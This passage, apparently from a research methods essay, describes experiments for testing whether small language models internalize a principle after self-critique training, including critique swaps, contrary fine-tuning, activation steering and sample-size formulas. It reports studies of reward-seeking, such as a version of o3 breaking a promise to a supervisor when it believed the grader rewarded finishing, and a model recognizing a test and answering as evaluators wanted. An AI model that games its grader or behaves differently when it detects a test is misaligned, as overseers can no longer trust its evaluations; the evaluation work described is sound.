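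A model that had internalized the principle might still continue a forced opening, because pretraining taught it to continue text. Comparing the four copies is therefore more informative than any single copy's score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that evidence of this shallow kind of safety doesn't establish that training changes only style.

### Altering the critique

A revision can improve on a draft without any help from the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had smaller and larger models revise the same drafts of writing tasks using the same critiques. The larger models followed the critiques more closely and improved the drafts more. When a larger model wrote the critique instead, a judge rated the critique higher, but on average the reviser followed it hardly any more closely and improved the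 draft hardly any more. Kim and colleagues therefore score the request, draft, critique and revision together, checking whether the revision improved the aspect of the draft that the critique named.

Researchers can test whether a critique causes the improvement by keeping the draft fixed and changing only the critique. The drawback of swapping in an irrelevant critique is that a good reviser would ignore it and fix the real fault anyway.

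Drafts with two real faults avoid this problem. Suppose a draft tells the user how to read a colleague's messages and also insults the colleague. The model revises it under three conditions: with a critique of the privacy violation, with a critique of the insult, and with no critique. If the critiques affect the revision, the model should remove the privacy violation more often after the privacy critique than after the insult critique, and the insult more often after the insult critique. The test could use Chacón Menke and Tan's rewriting instruction without its advice to refuse harmful questions, since that advice lets the model fix the answer while ignoring the critique.

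Some small models respond poorly even to accurate feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program to tell models exactly how many words to add or remove and which required phrases were missing. Llama 3.1 8B met the requirements within eight revisions in 79.4% of cases, compared with 9.6% for Qwen3 8B. Llama also beat three other models by at least 42 percentage points when they started from the same drafts. In a separate test with fixed drafts, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's median change in word count was zero, whether it was asked to remove ten words or add twenty.

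Length is easier to measure than respect for privacy, though a model that counts words badly may still understand a moral objection. Even so, a laboratory that tests only one model should first check that the model can make simple, unambiguous corrections. Otherwise, the laboratory could mistake that model's trouble with revising for a general fact about critiques.

The copies that write their own critiques need a slightly different test. After the model writes its critique, the researchers replace the critique with one that reaches the opposite conclusion and let the model finish. *RFEval* (2026) uses this approach with flawed reasoning and records whether the model then changes its reasoning, its answer or both. Some models changed their reasoning but not their answer.

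The model may also have settled on its answer before writing the critique. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for such answers in a model's activations before the reasoning starts. The written reasoning may matter more in hard cases. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), altering the reasoning had a lasting effect on an internal safety signal in hard cases, but the signal tended to recover in easy ones. Only a few cases of this kind were left after filtering, but the result suggests testing critiques on requests that the model finds difficult, since it may not need a critique to judge an easy one, such as a request for help poisoning someone.

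### A little contrary training

In the dispatch task, a small share of examples favouring profit made a model abandon the charter. The laboratory could repeat this with its four copies by training each on 4,000 more examples, 80 of which break the principle. It would then measure how far each copy's score on the conflict cases fell. As a control, another 80 examples could follow the principle in an unusually blunt style. If those lowered the score just as much, the copies would be sensitive to any unusual data, not specifically to violations.

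This test measures how well a principle holds up under further training, which isn't quite the same as whether the model has internalized it. A copy might apply the principle well in new cases and still change after training on contrary examples, because training is meant to change behaviour. The test is most useful for comparing copies that did equally well beforehand. If the copy trained on matching critiques withstands more contrary examples than the copy trained on wrong-principle critiques, the reasons in the matching critiques may have made the principle more stable.

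### Looking for the principle in the activations

Researchers can also look for the principle inside the model. A common method is to average the activations for requests that the principle forbids, do the same for requests it permits, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction that may represent the distinction. Nguyen and colleagues did this for refusal, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In all three models, training on answers alone produced a direction closer to the one from preference training than to the one from training with reasoning. Training with reasoning seems to have changed how the models implement refusal, although this doesn't mean that they represent the principle.

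To test for a privacy principle, researchers should use pairs of requests that contain the same alarming words and differ only in whether the person has consented. A direction found in the model's activations with requests about email should then also separate requests about diaries by consent. The researchers must compare this direction with the one in the model before self-critique training, because pretraining probably taught the model something about consent already.

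Even a clear representation may have no effect on behaviour. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that, partway through their written reasoning, several models had an internal signal that a request was harmful, as strong as the signal in well-trained models that refuse such requests. The signal then dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. A probe in the middle of the reasoning would detect the signal, but the model might still help with the request.

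Researchers can use activation steering to test whether a direction affects a model's decisions. If the direction represents consent, steering along it should change the decision on the diary requests but not on requests about explosives. Steering can also damage the model, so a change in refusals is convincing only if the model can still answer ordinary questions. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the answers-only version of Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal, its accuracy on general questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a low strength and to zero at a higher one. Gemma's accuracy remained stable.

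### Changing what the model believes about the grader

A model may also follow a principle because it recognizes a test or has learned what earns a reward. It would then do well on conflict cases as long as it thought the grader wanted principled answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting this. The paper studies large models from OpenAI, but much of the procedure would also work with a small one.

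They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the automated grader that scores the model prefers behaviour $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the second set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what the authorities want and never show an AI acting on it, since the model could imitate that. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour:

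$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{developer wants not-}f)\; -\; R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{developer wants } f)$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that users and developers want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues use documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because capable models can recognize the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and chose the option the evaluators presumably wanted.

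In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more than the earlier version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

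A small laboratory could write one set of documents in which the grader rewards respect for privacy and the developer wants every request fulfilled, and another with the roles reversed. If a copy of the model trained on these documents protected privacy only when they said the grader rewarded it, the copy's earlier success would be poor evidence of internalization. The main experiments used about 20 million tokens of documents per copy. For the open models, the team trained only a small set of added parameters, which keeps the cost manageable.

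A difference near zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might have ignored the documents. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method reliable, and their models sometimes failed to use in a task what they could recall when asked directly. This risk may be greater for small models, because the charter documents had little effect on Gemma 3 4B. The laboratory should therefore train a copy to please the grader on purpose and check that the method detects it. In the same check on gpt-oss-120b, the method gave the right result on all four coding tests for versions trained to please the grader or the developer. A version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of those tests.

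### How many prompts and training runs

Many of the earlier experiments used too few prompts to detect anything but large differences. Suppose one copy handles 50% of conflict cases correctly and another 60%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each copy needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385$$

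prompts. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 250 safe questions in *XSTest* would detect the same difference only about 62% of the time. A difference between 50% and 70% needs only about 90 prompts per copy.

The formula assumes that the copies receive different prompts. If both copies answer the same prompts, the researchers can use a paired test, which counts only the prompts where one copy succeeds and the other fails. If one copy alone succeeds on 15% of the prompts and the other alone on 5%, about 155 shared prompts are enough to detect the difference. Comparing the principle sensitivity of two methods takes more prompts, because each sensitivity is itself a difference between two rates. Detecting a ten-point gap between the two sensitivities would take nearly 800 separate prompts for each of the four rates when the rates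 are near 50%.

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce variation between training runs. Two copies trained on the same data in a different order can behave differently, and even one model can give different results when tested twice. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same version of Gemma twice with the same settings, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from a refusal to an answer. Training each of the four copies in the experiment three times would take twelve runs. If the copies with matching critiques beat those with wrong-principle critiques in only two of three runs, the laboratory should train more copies before writing more prompts.
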